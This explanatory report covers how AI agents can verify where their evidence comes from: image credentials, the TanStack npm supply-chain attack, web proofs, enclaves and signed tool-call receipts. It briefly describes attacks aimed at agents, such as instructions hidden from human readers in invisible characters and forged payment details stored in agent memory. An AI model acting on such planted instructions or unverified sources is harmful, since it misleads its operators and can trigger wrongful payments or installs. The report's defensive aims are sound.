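| Broken binding | This file and this manifest don't match | Somebody forged the picture |
| No credentials | Very little | The picture is fake, or a machine made it |

A trusted signature from the camera is decent evidence that a camera of that model recorded the picture, along with the reported time and place. The photographer may still have pointed the camera at a screen or at the warehouse next door, and the camera may have taken its location from a false signal. Some assertions in a manifest are ones the signer gathered from elsewhere rather than made itself. The claim lists these separately, and the agent should give them less weight.

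The name in an unknown signer's certificate doesn't prove who signed the file, because anyone can create a certificate with any name in it. The signature can still show that the same key signed several files. If that key has signed a hundred pictures that turned out to be accurate, the agent has some reason to believe the next one.

A broken binding has many innocent causes, such as a website that shrank the image and kept the old manifest. According to C2PA, the validator can't tell whether the file was altered or the manifest belongs to another file. C2PA asks software that displays such a manifest to warn users against attributing its content to the signer. The purchasing agent should likewise treat the picture as unsigned. It shouldn't treat the picture as a proven fake, because a competitor could then discredit a genuine photograph by changing one pixel and passing it on.

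### The Nikon Z6III and revoked certificates

A genuine camera can sign a picture that it did not take. The Nikon Z6III reportedly did this in 2025, soon after Nikon added Content Credentials to it. The camera's multiple-exposure function merges a new shot with an image already on the memory card, and according to press accounts, the camera signed the result even when the stored image came from somewhere else. A dark second shot would leave the stored image almost unchanged. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued.

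The cryptography worked in this case, with a genuine key and a correct signature, but the camera's record of where the picture came from was false. None of the eight steps above could have detected that. IPTC notes that Nikon's cameras use older versions of the standard, but a newer version would not by itself have helped, because the fault was in which images the camera would sign. Conformance testing might have caught it if the testers had thought to check that function.

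Revocation also affects genuine pictures from the same cameras. Under version 2.3, a picture signed earlier can stay valid only if it has a trusted timestamp from before the revocation. Read literally, the rules also require the certificate authority's answer about the certificate to cover the time of signing, but an answer fetched today normally covers only a short period around today. A photographer is safest if her software fetched the answer "good" before the revocation and stored it in the manifest with the timestamp. Cameras often can't do this because they sign without an internet connection. Somebody can add both later, but many photographers presumably won't, and their genuine pictures will then fail verification along with the forged ones.

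Some forgeries pass the stored check for the same reason. If a forger obtained the timestamp and the "good" response before the revocation, the picture still passes afterwards. A validator that never goes online may not detect the revocation even without them. When a flaw like this becomes public, the factory shouldn't wait for the certificate system to resolve the problem. It can add a rule to its admission check that treats pictures from the affected model as unsigned.

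### Why missing credentials show little

Manifests are easy to lose. IPTC describes them as "removable by design", since many legitimate tools delete metadata, the descriptive data stored in a picture's file. Content management systems and the networks that deliver web pages often do so unless configured otherwise. A screenshot doesn't contain the manifest either. LinkedIn shows a small "cr" mark on pictures with valid credentials, but the copy it displays no longer contains them, so an agent that downloaded the picture from the page would find no credentials.

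Most content probably never had credentials, because the standard is voluntary and support for it is recent. In February 2026 C2PA announced that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 54 products on the conformance list, and neither number shows what share of pictures carry a manifest. C2PA's guidance and IPTC's answers give no survival rate for credentials on pictures that pass through social platforms. Knowing that rate and the share of pictures with a manifest would be very useful for setting an agent's rules.

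A small calculation shows why the share matters. Suppose 3 percent of genuine news photographs reach the agent with their credentials intact, and no fake ones do. Let $G$ and $F$ stand for a genuine and a fake picture, and $N$ for finding no credentials. Then

$$\frac{P(G \mid N)}{P(F \mid N)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(F)} \cdot \frac{0.97}{1}$$

If the agent was 90 percent sure that the flood picture was genuine, the missing manifest lowers its confidence to 89.7 percent. If the source signed everything and 95 percent of its pictures kept their credentials on the way to the agent, the factor would be 0.05 and the agent's confidence would drop to 31 percent. So a missing manifest is informative when the agent knows that the source signs its files and the route preserves manifests. France Télévisions, for instance, signs its daily news broadcast, so an unsigned file supposedly straight from its server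 is suspicious, while an unsigned clip of the same broadcast on a social platform is not.

C2PA advises readers to treat content with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously", and IPTC reasonably hopes that a missing manifest will one day be a warning sign. But an agent that rejected pictures without a manifest today would reject most of the genuine ones it encounters.

The law may raise the share of files that are marked, at least among AI-generated ones. The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to add machine-readable marks that make their output detectable as artificial. Systems on the market before August 2026 appear to have until 2 December 2026 to comply. California's AI Transparency Act, on the timetable legislators set in 2025, requires large providers from August 2026 to embed hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. From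 January 2027, it also prohibits large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data where keeping it is feasible.

### Recovery by watermark or fingerprint

An agent can sometimes recover a lost manifest if the signer also stored a copy in an online repository. If the picture carries an invisible watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels that encodes an identifier, the agent's software can read the identifier and use it to look up the manifest. The software can also compute a fingerprint from the picture's visible features and compare it with stored fingerprints, much as a music app recognises a song. Watermarks and fingerprints can both survive cropping, colour changes and screenshots. Google adds a watermark called SynthID to Gemini's images as well as C2PA metadata, and IPTC reports that OpenAI has announced it will do the same.

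A recovered manifest is weaker evidence than an intact one. If a platform has recompressed the picture, the hash in the recovered manifest won't match, so the agent knows only that its picture resembles one that somebody signed. Fingerprints produce false matches, and C2PA recommends that a person review the matches. Watermarks can be removed and sometimes forged. In the worst case, an attacker copies the watermark from a genuine flood picture onto a fake one, and the repository returns the genuine picture's manifest for the fake.

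IPTC suggests storing a preview image in the repository so that it can be compared with the picture being checked. A model that can read images might do this passably, but it could miss small changes that matter, such as an edit that raises the water level. A visual match is not a signature check, so a recovered manifest is better used as a lead to the original file, which the agent can then request from the publisher and validate.

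### PDF files and text

The purchasing agent reads many more documents than photographs. PDF files have had their own digital signatures since 2000, and C2PA also covers them, along with common Office formats. PDFs need special rules because programs can append changes to the file and leave the earlier content in place. C2PA allows one set of manifests for each such addition. If an addition contains two sets, the validator ignores both but still accepts those from earlier versions of the document. The agent should then check that it is reading the signed version, since a later addition may have changed the prices.

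C2PA added support for plain text later, in version 2.3, and version 2.4 has three methods, according to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. One of them encodes the whole manifest in invisible characters at the end of the text, so that it survives copying and pasting. Source code, configuration files and markup can carry a visible block with a fixed opening and closing line, which WritersLogic's *c2pa-structured-text 0.1.0* (2026) implements. Both packages are developer tools, and they aren't evidence that many publishers sign text.

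Attackers can use invisible characters to hide instructions from human readers, so a careful operator may delete these characters before a text reaches the model. That would also delete the manifest, so the admission check has to validate the manifest before cleaning the text. The signature covers the whole text, so a paragraph quoted from a signed report can't be validated alone. If one agent passes such a paragraph to another, it should include the full signed document.

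## Signed software: the TanStack packages of May 2026

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. Each version had a valid signed record that traced it to TanStack's own release process. The case matters for coding agents because installing a package usually means running its author's code, often on a machine that holds passwords and keys.

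Suppose a coding agent maintains the factory's internal ordering website. To install the latest version of react-router, the TanStack library that picks the page to show for each web address, the agent runs one command. The npm program finds the newest suitable version in the public npm registry, downloads it, and compares its hash with the one in the registry. It does the same for every library that react-router needs. It also writes the hashes into a lockfile so that later installations get the same files, but none of these steps shows who made the new version.

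Agents often install packages, usually without anyone reviewing them first. The security company Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies (Help Net Security, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, 2026). These figures are only a rough guide because they come from a vendor and cover a few dozen organisations.

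### The provenance chain of a package

Three standards connect a package to its source code. In-toto defines the format of the signed statement, which consists of a subject (the name and hash of a file) and a set of claims about it. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, defines which claims describe a build and how well a build platform must protect them. Sigstore provides the signatures. For a package on npm with source code on GitHub, they work together like this:

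1. A maintainer merges a change into the project's main branch. This starts a workflow, a script that GitHub runs on a temporary machine to build, test and publish the package.
2. GitHub gives the running job a signed identity token that states the repository, the workflow, the branch and the commit, which is the exact version of the source code.
3. The npm program creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio verifies the token and issues a certificate that contains the same details and expires after about ten minutes.
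4. The npm program writes an in-toto statement with the hash of the finished package, signs it and discards the private key.
5. Sigstore enters the signature in a transparency log. The entry shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid, so the signature still counts after the certificate has expired.
6. The registry exchanges an identity token for permission to publish, which also expires within minutes. npm calls this trusted publishing, and it replaces the permanent passwords that thieves used to steal.

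A thief therefore has no permanent key to steal. But any program that runs inside the job may be able to get an identity token and use it to obtain a real certificate for any file. The arrangement depends on the job running only the code that the maintainers intended.

A verifier reads four main fields in the finished record. According to the SLSA project's account of the attack, the malicious packages had the right value in all of them:

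| Field | What the verifier compares it with | Value in the malicious packages |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact hash | The hash of the downloaded file | The same hash |
| Builder | The build platforms it accepts | GitHub's own hosted machines |
| Repository | The project's known repository | TanStack/router |
| Workflow | The project's known release workflow | The release workflow on the main branch |

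The expected values have to come from the factory's own records. A tool that only verifies signatures would also accept a properly signed package from a stranger's repository.

### The attack on 11 May

TanStack published the most direct account, its *Postmortem*, the same day. An outsider proposed a change to a TanStack repository, and an automatic check ran the outsider's code before anyone approved it. The check shared a cache, a store of previously downloaded files, with the release workflow. The code left altered files in the cache, and the outsider then withdrew the proposal.

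Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix. The release workflow started and loaded the altered files, and malicious code in them took the job's identity token and published packages directly to npm. The workflow's tests failed, so its own publishing step never ran. A second merge triggered the same sequence. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, the registry accepted 84 malicious versions, two for each of the 42 packages. OSV's security advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) confirms that nobody had changed the release workflow itself.

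The malware stole credentials from machines that installed it. It also published infected versions of other packages that the victim maintained. The SLSA project reports that it spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral and the software company UiPath.

TanStack had no internal alert for the attack and learned of it from an outside researcher at about 19:50. It could attach warnings to the malicious versions but couldn't delete most of them, because npm doesn't let maintainers remove a package that other packages depend on. TanStack says that waiting for npm's security team to remove them added hours during which people could still install them.

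The attacker had also entered "claude" as the author of the malicious commit, with a matching invented email address. Git, the program that records changes to source code, accepts any author name, so an agent shouldn't treat the name on an unsigned commit as evidence of origin.

### Level 2, not Level 3

Several reports said the packages carried "valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations". The signatures were valid, but the level was wrong. SLSA has three build levels:

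- At Level 1, a provenance record exists.
- At Level 2, a hosted platform runs the build, and the record has a signature that a verifier can check.
- At Level 3, the platform also prevents builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach.

A SLSA level describes the build platform. A valid signature doesn't establish that level, so a verifier has to learn from another source which level a builder reaches. The SLSA project says that npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2, and that the platform that built the TanStack packages lacked the isolation Level 3 requires.

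The facts support this answer, although the project has an obvious interest in saying that the top level of its standard didn't fail. Level 3 explicitly forbids one build from putting false entries into a cache that another build uses, and TanStack's postmortem describes this happening. Level 3 also forbids a build from accessing the platform's signing secrets, but here the malicious code obtained the identity it needed to sign.

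Level 2 does protect against an outsider who publishes a package with a misleading name and claims that it comes from a well-known repository, because outsiders can't get a certificate for a repository they don't control. The TanStack attacker got a certificate for the real repository by running code inside its release job.

### Checks that the packages would have passed

Requiring the expected builder, repository and workflow would not have stopped this attack, because all three were correct. The check is still worth making because it stops impostors, but the agent should not identify the repository by name alone. In October 2026, Help Net Security reported a flaw that had exposed more than 1,500 npm packages. npm had identified the repository allowed to publish each package only by its name, so if a maintainer renamed the repository, a stranger could register the old name and publish new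 versions with valid provenance.

Help Net Security advises users to check that the provenance names the right repository. This works if they know the new name, but an agent that had stored the old one would find a match. GitHub also gives each repository a permanent number, which doesn't change when the repository is renamed. Sigstore's certificates can include this number, so the agent should store and compare it. GitHub has since changed npm to tie a package to the repository's permanent identity when the package is first successfully published. In its statement, GitHub doesn't say whether this covers packages that maintainers had set up earlier.

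If TanStack had required source attestations, which SLSA added in version 1.2, they would probably have passed as well. These are signed records of who wrote a commit, who reviewed it, and whether the project's protections were switched on when it entered the repository. The records would have described legitimate commits, because the commits that started the release were genuine fixes merged by a maintainer and the malicious code never entered the main branch.

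They would help far more against a later attack. On 9 September 2026, somebody with access to a maintainer's account put malicious code into the source of dforge-mcp, a program that connects AI agents to tools. The project's own workflow then built and published it with valid provenance. "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest," the security company CloudSEK wrote, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*. A rule requiring a second person to approve every commit, with a signed record of the approval, could have exposed the malicious one. *OIDC Provenance Didn’t Save TanStack or Red Hat*, a blog post by the vendor getcommit.dev, describes a similar attack on 32 Red Hat packages on 1 June, also through a compromised GitHub account.

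A trusted verifier can check every record for hundreds of dependencies once, apply a policy and sign a verification summary, so that an agent has to check only the summary's signature. This saves work but doesn't add a new test. If the policy had required a valid signature, the expected builder and a reviewed commit, the verifier would have signed a favourable summary for the malicious packages, and every agent relying on it would have wrongly trusted them. A summary would have helped only if the verifier had also scanned or rebuilt the packages.

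### Isolated builds

Level 3 isolation would have stopped the attack at the cache, because the check that ran the outsider's code could not have altered anything the release job later loaded. It would also have kept the signing key from any malicious code that entered the job some other way.

According to the SLSA project, GitHub projects can reach Level 3 only if they build with a shared workflow instead of writing their own. The agent then has to trust whoever controls the shared workflow. This is usually an improvement, because there are fewer shared workflows than projects and more people examine each one.

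GitHub has now closed much of the route this attacker took. Since June 2026, workflow runs that outsiders can trigger may read the main branch's cache but not write to it. By default, GitHub's standard tool for fetching source code also won't fetch an outsider's code in the situations attackers exploit most often. These changes leave the signing identity in the build job, so they don't amount to Level 3. According to heise online's *After cyberattacks*, TanStack switched off its caches and removed the type of trigger that had let the outsider's code run.

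Isolation also does little to stop malicious code that arrives by an approved route. If one of the libraries that TanStack uses had been malicious, an isolated build would have included it and accurately recorded doing so. *Kettle* (2026) describes a stronger design with the same limitation. It runs the build in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine protected from the company that runs it, and ties the provenance record to a statement signed by the hardware. But if that environment had loaded the altered cache without checking its contents, it would still have built the malicious packages.

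### Independent rebuilds

A rebuild would have been the most direct test of the packages themselves. An independent party takes the source code named in the provenance record, builds it on separate machines and compares the result with the published package. Let $s$ be the source, $e$ everything else that enters the build, such as tools and cached files, and $B$ the build process. The publisher and the rebuilder then produce

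$$a = B(s, e), \qquad a' = B(s, e').$$

In the TanStack case, $s$ was clean and the malicious code came from $e$. The rebuilder wouldn't have used TanStack's cache, so $a'$ would have lacked that code and $H(a')$ would have differed from $H(a)$. In the dforge-mcp case, the malicious code was in $s$, so both builds would have contained it and the hashes could have matched.

The comparison needs a reproducible build, one that produces the same bytes each time. Many builds aren't reproducible, for harmless reasons such as a timestamp in a file or a slightly different tool version. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove an attack, but it is a reason to hold the package back and look at the differences.

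An agent can avoid the comparison by installing the rebuilder's copy instead of the original. The SLSA project notes that a compromise of the original build doesn't affect this copy, whether or not the build is reproducible. The agent then depends on the rebuilder's honesty and security rather than the publisher's. It also has to wait for the rebuild to finish, so it can't install a version minutes after its release.

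### Alerts from failed runs

Both release runs failed, yet npm received packages from them. Standard verification tools don't check for this combination. The SLSA project suggests watching for it and says an alert could have shortened the exposure "by hours".

That seems optimistic. The first run ended at 19:20:47, eight seconds after the registry began receiving packages from it. An immediate alert would have come about half an hour before the researcher's report and given the maintainers five and a half minutes to stop the second run, which was already under way. The longer delay came afterwards, when they couldn't delete the packages.

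The same signal could work better for an agent as a condition for installing a package. The provenance record usually identifies the run that produced the package, so the agent's software can check on GitHub how that run ended. It has to wait for the run to finish, because a legitimate package can also appear in the registry shortly before its run ends. With this rule, the agent would have rejected all 84 versions.

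But the signal existed only because the attacker was careless. The malicious code broke the tests, which TanStack considers lucky, and TanStack says a more careful attacker could have published unnoticed for hours longer. A future attacker can avoid the signal by making sure that the run succeeds.

### Waiting, and asking a person

Waiting a few days before installing a new version is cruder than these checks, but it might have protected the factory best. The researcher reported the TanStack packages about half an hour after the first one appeared. The malicious dforge-mcp version was the latest release for less than 36 minutes. On 8 October 2026, researchers detected a malicious release of a package from Tensorlake, a platform for running AI agents, about 11 minutes after publication, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). An agent that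 only installed versions at least three days old would probably have avoided all three.

Somebody noticed these attacks quickly, so they make waiting look more effective than it is. A malicious release that nobody notices for a month would get past the rule. Waiting also delays fixes for known security holes. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has waited three days by default since July 2026 but makes an exception for security updates. An agent that copies this rule should use a vulnerability database, not the release notes, to check whether an update is a security fix, because an attacker can write "urgent security fix" in the notes.

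npm introduced staged publishing later in May. The release workflow places a new version in a queue, and a maintainer must approve it with a second login factor before anyone can install it. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes a setting that restricts a project's workflow to this queue. With that setting, the TanStack attacker could not have used the workflow's token to release anything. A maintainer could still have approved the packages out of habit, though 42 of them from a failed run should have looked odd. Since September, npm has also required a malware scan to finish before approval, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). Staging is optional, so an agent can't assume that a package has gone through it.

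npm 12, which came out in July, no longer runs a dependency's install scripts unless the user allows them. This would have kept the TanStack malware from starting during installation. It would not have stopped the dforge-mcp malware, which started only when somebody launched the program. A coding agent often installs a package and runs it a moment later to test its work, so it gains less from the new default than it might seem. The agent also shouldn't have the authority to allow install scripts just because an error message asks for them.

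### What the valid provenance established

An agent that checked a malicious version of react-router on the evening of 11 May could have correctly concluded that a job in TanStack's release workflow, running on GitHub's machines for the main branch, had obtained a certificate, and that somebody had used it to sign this exact file. This information was also useful afterwards, because such a record identifies the repository and run that investigators need to examine.

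The agent could not have concluded that the file came from the source code in the repository. *Software Supply Chain Smells* (2026), a paper on warning signs in software dependencies, states that provenance gives "substantial security guarantees about the source code origin". At Level 2, provenance guarantees this only if nothing else has entered the build. The record named the correct commit, but that commit did not contain the malicious code. The record also did not show that the tests had passed, that the workflow's own publishing step had run, or that any maintainer had meant to release a new version.

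The factory should therefore require valid provenance from the expected repository before installing a package, but not treat it as sufficient. For a routine update, waiting a few days and checking the run's outcome are almost no burden. For a package that will run near the factory's payment credentials, it would be reasonable to also require a Level 3 builder or a matching independent rebuild, and to have the agent first test the new version on a machine that holds no credentials.

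## Web pages and API responses: proving what a server sent

Most web servers don't sign what they send, so an agent that reads a figure on a website usually can't prove to anyone else where the figure came from. A web proof addresses this by having a second party take part in the encrypted connection and then vouch for what the server sent. The proof is only as reliable as that second party, and it doesn't show that the figure is right.

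Suppose the bolt supplier delivers on credit only to customers with at least 4,000 euros in the bank. The factory's purchasing agent, A, logs in to the factory's bank, reads a balance of 4,200 euros and reports it to the supplier's agent, B. But B was not part of that connection, and A has an obvious reason to exaggerate.

### Why a saved session proves nothing

A could save every byte of its TLS session and send it to B. During the handshake, the bank signs the values from which the two sides derive their keys. This signature is good evidence, but it doesn't cover anything the bank sends afterwards. The response carries only an authentication tag and, as with the price list downloaded over TLS, A holds the session key $K$, so it could compute a valid tag for a response it made up.

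So A can complete a genuine handshake, replace the real response showing a balance of 42 euros with one showing 4,200, encrypt the fake with $K$ and compute a valid tag. B can't distinguish the result from a real session. TLSNotary, an open-source project that develops web proofs, notes that a client can "trivially generate fake transcripts locally".

### The web proof in VET, step by step

The remedy is to keep A from ever holding the whole key. A third party, called the notary, runs the client's side of the connection together with A. The bank sees an ordinary customer and doesn't have to change anything. Dan Smidt proposed the idea on a Bitcoin forum in April 2013, according to TLSNotary (2025). *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach et al., 2025) uses TLSNotary's software to apply the idea to AI agents.

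1. A connects to the bank. A and the notary carry out the handshake jointly, and each ends up with a share of the session key. In simplified form, $K = K_A \oplus K_N$, where $\oplus$ combines the shares bit by bit and neither share reveals anything about $K$.
2. A writes its request, which includes its login token. The two encrypt it by secure multi-party computation, a technique for computing a joint result without showing each other the inputs.
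3. The bank sends its encrypted response. A and the notary process it jointly, but only A can read the text. A can't substitute another response, because it would need the notary's share to compute a valid tag.
4. The notary signs a commitment to the transcript of the request and the response.
5. A sends B the signed commitment and the parts of the transcript that it wants to disclose, such as the address it requested and the balance. It keeps the login token and the list of transactions hidden.
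6. B verifies the notary's signature, checks that the disclosed parts match the commitment, and checks that the server was the bank's.

A can mislead B by hiding parts of a response. If the bank sent a balance of 300 euros and a credit limit of 4,200, A could disclose only the 4,200 and claim it is the balance. VET therefore gives every agent an identity document. For each server, the document specifies how the agent builds its request and extracts the answer, and identifies both procedures by their hashes. B applies the same procedures to the transcript and accepts the claim only if they produce 4,200. Since the agent's operator writes this document, B should inspect the procedures before relying on them.

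Grigor and colleagues concede that their scheme doesn't guarantee freshness, so A could present last month's proof. They suggest adding timestamps or public random values. For a single query, B could also send A a nonce to include in a request field that the bank ignores. If A discloses that field, B knows that the session took place after B sent the nonce.

### Collusion between client and notary

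If A and the notary combine their shares, they have the whole key and can forge the bank's response without contacting its account system. B would still see a valid proof. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) warns against treating a web proof as something anyone can verify, because the proof convinces only "whoever trusts the verifier that witnessed it".

B should therefore decide which notaries it accepts. In VET, the notary's public key is in the identity document, so an operator could name a notary that he runs himself. The safest arrangement is for B to act as the notary. B then doesn't have to trust any third party about the connection, but it has to be online during A's session. It also can't use the proof to convince another agent unless that agent trusts B.

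When B can't take part, several independent organisations can share the notary's role, or the notary can run in a trusted execution environment (an enclave). Grigor and colleagues found that using an enclave lengthened a 32-message session from 136 to 152 seconds.

They also argue that trusting a notary is a "strictly weaker" assumption than trusting secure hardware. This is convincing for A's privacy, because the cryptography prevents the notary from reading the session. It is much less convincing for B, who mainly worries about forgery, because an ordinary notary's operator can forge a proof with his own signing key. An enclave makes that harder.

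### Time and data

Grigor and colleagues mostly measured calls to language models, but their messages were about the size of a balance query, with a 500-byte request and a 1 KB response. A direct call to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds. With a notary, the first message took 2.5 seconds. The 32nd took 6.6 seconds because each request repeats the conversation so far.

By the 32nd message, four of the five models took more than three times as long as without a notary, and the fastest model took nearly eight times as long, although the paper describes the overhead as typically below a factor of three. A single balance query avoids this growth in overhead but needs about 1.5 seconds of setup, which the times per message appear to leave out.

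The amount of data is a tighter limit. The public notary in the test accepted up to 4 KB of outgoing and 16 KB of incoming data per session, and the researchers' own notary accepted up to 64 KB each way. An account balance from a bank's API fits easily, but many full web pages would not.

These tests ran in data centres with very fast connections. TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) gives times for simulated consumer connections, with a 1 KB request and a 2 KB response:

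| Connection | Joint connection | Proxy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 s | 1.6 s |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Fibre | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |

The joint connection described above is slow mainly because A has to upload about 30 MB of material for the joint computation before the handshake begins. At 5 megabits per second, that takes around 52 seconds. Long requests require especially large uploads. TLSNotary estimated that, with a 2025 upgrade, each kilobyte sent would add about 10 MB of upload, while each kilobyte received would add only 40 KB.

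Proxy mode is a newer, faster alternative. The notary forwards A's encrypted traffic to the bank and keeps a copy. A holds the whole key, but the response reaches the notary first, so A can't replace it. Afterwards, A gives a zero-knowledge proof that the recorded traffic belongs to the session and contains the text A discloses.

This method is secure only if nobody tampers with the traffic between the notary and the bank. If A gave the session keys to an accomplice on that route, the accomplice could replace the bank's response before it reached the notary. The bank also sees the notary's network address instead of A's, and may block that address if it belongs to a data centre. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) recommends the joint connection for financial proofs, which seems right for a credit decision.

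Xie and Wang report in *Unearthing the Reality of zkTLS* that a protocol from the company Primus is up to ten times as fast as other joint methods. Primus hosts the benchmark, so an independent test would be more convincing.

TLSNotary is also still maturing. It supports only TLS 1.2, so it can't produce a proof for a bank that accepts only the newer TLS 1.3. PSE's *TLSNotary*, a roadmap from the group that develops the software, lists TLS 1.3 work as paused and a production release as planned for the second half of 2026. The project has since announced a first beta and says real deployments use its software.

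### Signed responses

It would be simpler if the bank signed its responses. HTTP Message Signatures, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 9421 in 2024, is a standard way to do this. The server lists the parts of the message to protect, such as the status code and date, and signs them. It can also sign parts of the request, so that B can see which request the bank was answering. B needs only the bank's public key to check the signature, and A can forward the response to any number of other agents.

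B has to verify the signature and read the list of parts it protects. Under the standard, the server signs the body of a response indirectly, by putting a hash of the body in a header and signing that header. If the bank leaves the header off the list, A can change the balance and the hash without invalidating the signature. B also needs the whole body to recompute the hash, so A can't hide the factory's transactions unless the bank offers a response that contains only the balance.

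The main obstacle is that the bank has to change its systems, and it may see little benefit in helping customers prove things to strangers. If a server does sign its responses, B should prefer the signature to a web proof, because the signature doesn't require a notary.

### Fetching the page in an enclave

An enclave can also fetch the page for A. A gives it the login token, and the enclave contacts the bank, reads the response and signs the result. B has to trust the program inside the enclave and either the hardware's maker or the cloud company that vouches for the hardware. In Grigor and colleagues' tests, fetching through an enclave took at most about 20 percent longer than a direct call.

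The enclave provides less privacy because it handles the login token and the full response in readable form. Grigor and colleagues' trading agent therefore uses an enclave for public market data and web proofs for its calls to Claude, which contain a secret key and possibly private prompts. A trading decision took 5.8 seconds with web proofs for those calls, compared with 4.2 seconds with an enclave.

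At least one commercial service, Peer, has moved from web proofs to an enclave. Peer exchanges ordinary money for cryptocurrency and releases funds after a proof of payment. According to TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026), Peer used to check payments with a form of proxy mode, with itself as the only notary, and each check took about 30 seconds. An enclave in Amazon's cloud now does the check in under a second.

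TLSNotary says it would rather Peer had kept web proofs, but it concedes that the change makes forgery harder. Previously, anyone who controlled Peer's signing key could approve a payment that never happened. Now they would also have to defeat Amazon's protections. TLSNotary objects that the user's login token now leaves the user's device, and argues that a web proof with the notary inside an enclave would have protected both sides. The 30-second figure is also a little unfair to web proofs, since it comes from an older system and TLSNotary's proxy mode now takes one or two seconds.

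### A zero-knowledge proof without a notary

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme with no notary. A runs its program in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a proof that the program ran correctly on hidden inputs. These inputs include A's record of the TLS session and the session keys. The program checks the bank's certificate, derives the keys, decrypts the response, verifies its tag and then processes the balance.

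This scheme, as described, doesn't stop A from lying. A can complete a real handshake with the bank, use the session key to forge a response showing 4,200 euros, and give it to the virtual machine. The certificate is genuine, the keys are correct and the tag is valid, so the machine produces a valid proof of a false claim. Lin and colleagues' claim that an attacker can't forge a session without breaking TLS holds for an outsider, but not for an attacker who controls the agent's computer, which has the keys. Their list of threats includes such an attacker.

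Unlike the other methods, the virtual machine lets B verify a calculation without seeing its inputs. For example, A can prove the sum of three account balances without revealing each balance. This would be useful if the input were a transcript signed by a notary, and PSE plans to build such a machine into TLSNotary. For now, generating proofs is slow. In Lin and colleagues' prototype, a proof for each turn of a conversation took about 40 seconds to generate on a computer with an Apple M1 chip, though B could verify it in less than a tenth of a second.

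| Method | Who must change their systems | Whom B must trust about what the bank sent | Who sees A's login token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web proof | A, and someone must run a notary | The notary, and in proxy mode also the network | A and the bank |
| Signed response | The bank | The bank | A and the bank |
| Enclave | A, and someone must run the enclave | The hardware's maker or cloud company, and the enclave's program | A, the bank and the enclave |
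| Virtual machine without a notary | A | A | A and the bank |

### What the proof says about the balance

If the notary is honest and the request contains a nonce, B can conclude that the bank's server sent the figure 4,200 after B asked for it. The figure could still be wrong if the bank made a mistake or hasn't booked yesterday's card payments yet. Grigor and colleagues assume that the server behaves correctly.

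Even a correct balance may not show whether the factory can pay. Unless A discloses the account holder's name, the account could belong to somebody else. The factory could have five accounts, four of them overdrawn, and prove the balance of the fifth. It could also borrow 4,000 euros for an hour, obtain the proof and return the money. The bank's record is still about the best evidence of a balance, so a more elaborate proof would add little. If the supplier is worried about being paid, its agent should ask for a deposit or a bank guarantee.

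### A post on a reputable site

The gap is much wider when a site publishes other people's words. To convince the factory that a bolt passed its load test, the supplier's agent might offer a web proof of a post on a respected engineering forum. The notary is honest, and the forum's server did send the text. But anyone can open an account there, so the forum's good reputation is no reason to believe the post. The supplier could have written it, fetched it through the notary and deleted it a minute later.

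Selective disclosure makes this worse, because the supplier could reveal the sentence about the bolt and hide the username and a reply that calls the test a fake. Some pages also repeat whatever a visitor types. A search for "the bolt passed its load test" may return "No results for the bolt passed its load test", and the supplier could disclose only the last six words. To prevent this, the factory's agent should require the supplier to reveal the requested address, the username, the date and the surrounding text, and should extract the claim using a rule it approved beforehand.

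Answers from a language model need the same care, since a model will often write whatever it is prompted to write. A proof that Anthropic's server sent the word "buy" means little unless the recipient knows the prompt, or at least knows that it followed a fixed template.

A post is stronger evidence if it comes from an account the factory knows, such as an independent testing laboratory's. The web proof then shows that the forum attributed the text to the laboratory's account. The factory must still trust the forum to keep intruders out of that account, and the laboratory to have tested the bolt properly.

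## Tool results and agent memory: keeping the record of origin

An agent gets most of its evidence through tools and often acts on it days later, using notes it wrote itself. The signature on an original document doesn't cover those notes. A signed record of a note's sources can partly replace that signature, but the agent also needs a rule for which sources it may rely on for each detail of an action.

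Suppose the factory buys 40,000 bolts at 8 cents each. The supplier emails a signed invoice, number 1187, for 3,200 euros, payable to its account ending in 4417. An hour later, an unsigned email arrives in the supplier's name with a new account, ending in 9902. The purchasing agent reads both messages with an email tool and stores a note: "Invoice 1187, 3,200 euros, due on the 14th, pay to account 9902." A week later, the agent retrieves the note and uses it to fill in a payment order.

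The supplier's signature still verifies the invoice but not the note, because even a perfect summary is a different text with a different hash. The agent's software could sign the note, but that would show only that the agent wrote it. Someone who reads the note a week later can't tell that the account number came from the second email.

### Receipts for tool calls

The record has to start when the tool returns the emails. Maxwell (2026), in *Epistemic Guard*, describes an open-source program that writes a signed receipt for every tool call. In simplified form, it contains

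$$r = \big(\text{tool},\ \text{arguments},\ H(\text{result}),\ \text{outcome},\ \text{time}\big), \qquad s = \mathrm{Sign}(k, r).$$

For the invoice, the receipt would list the email tool, the message the agent requested, the hash of the returned text, and the time. The factory can use the hash to check a text but not to recover it, so it also has to keep the text.

Maxwell's program runs as a separate process between the agent and its tools. It removes the signing key from the settings it passes to each tool, so neither the agent nor a tool should be able to write its own receipts. It also records whether a call succeeded, failed, stopped partway or never ran because the tool rejected it.

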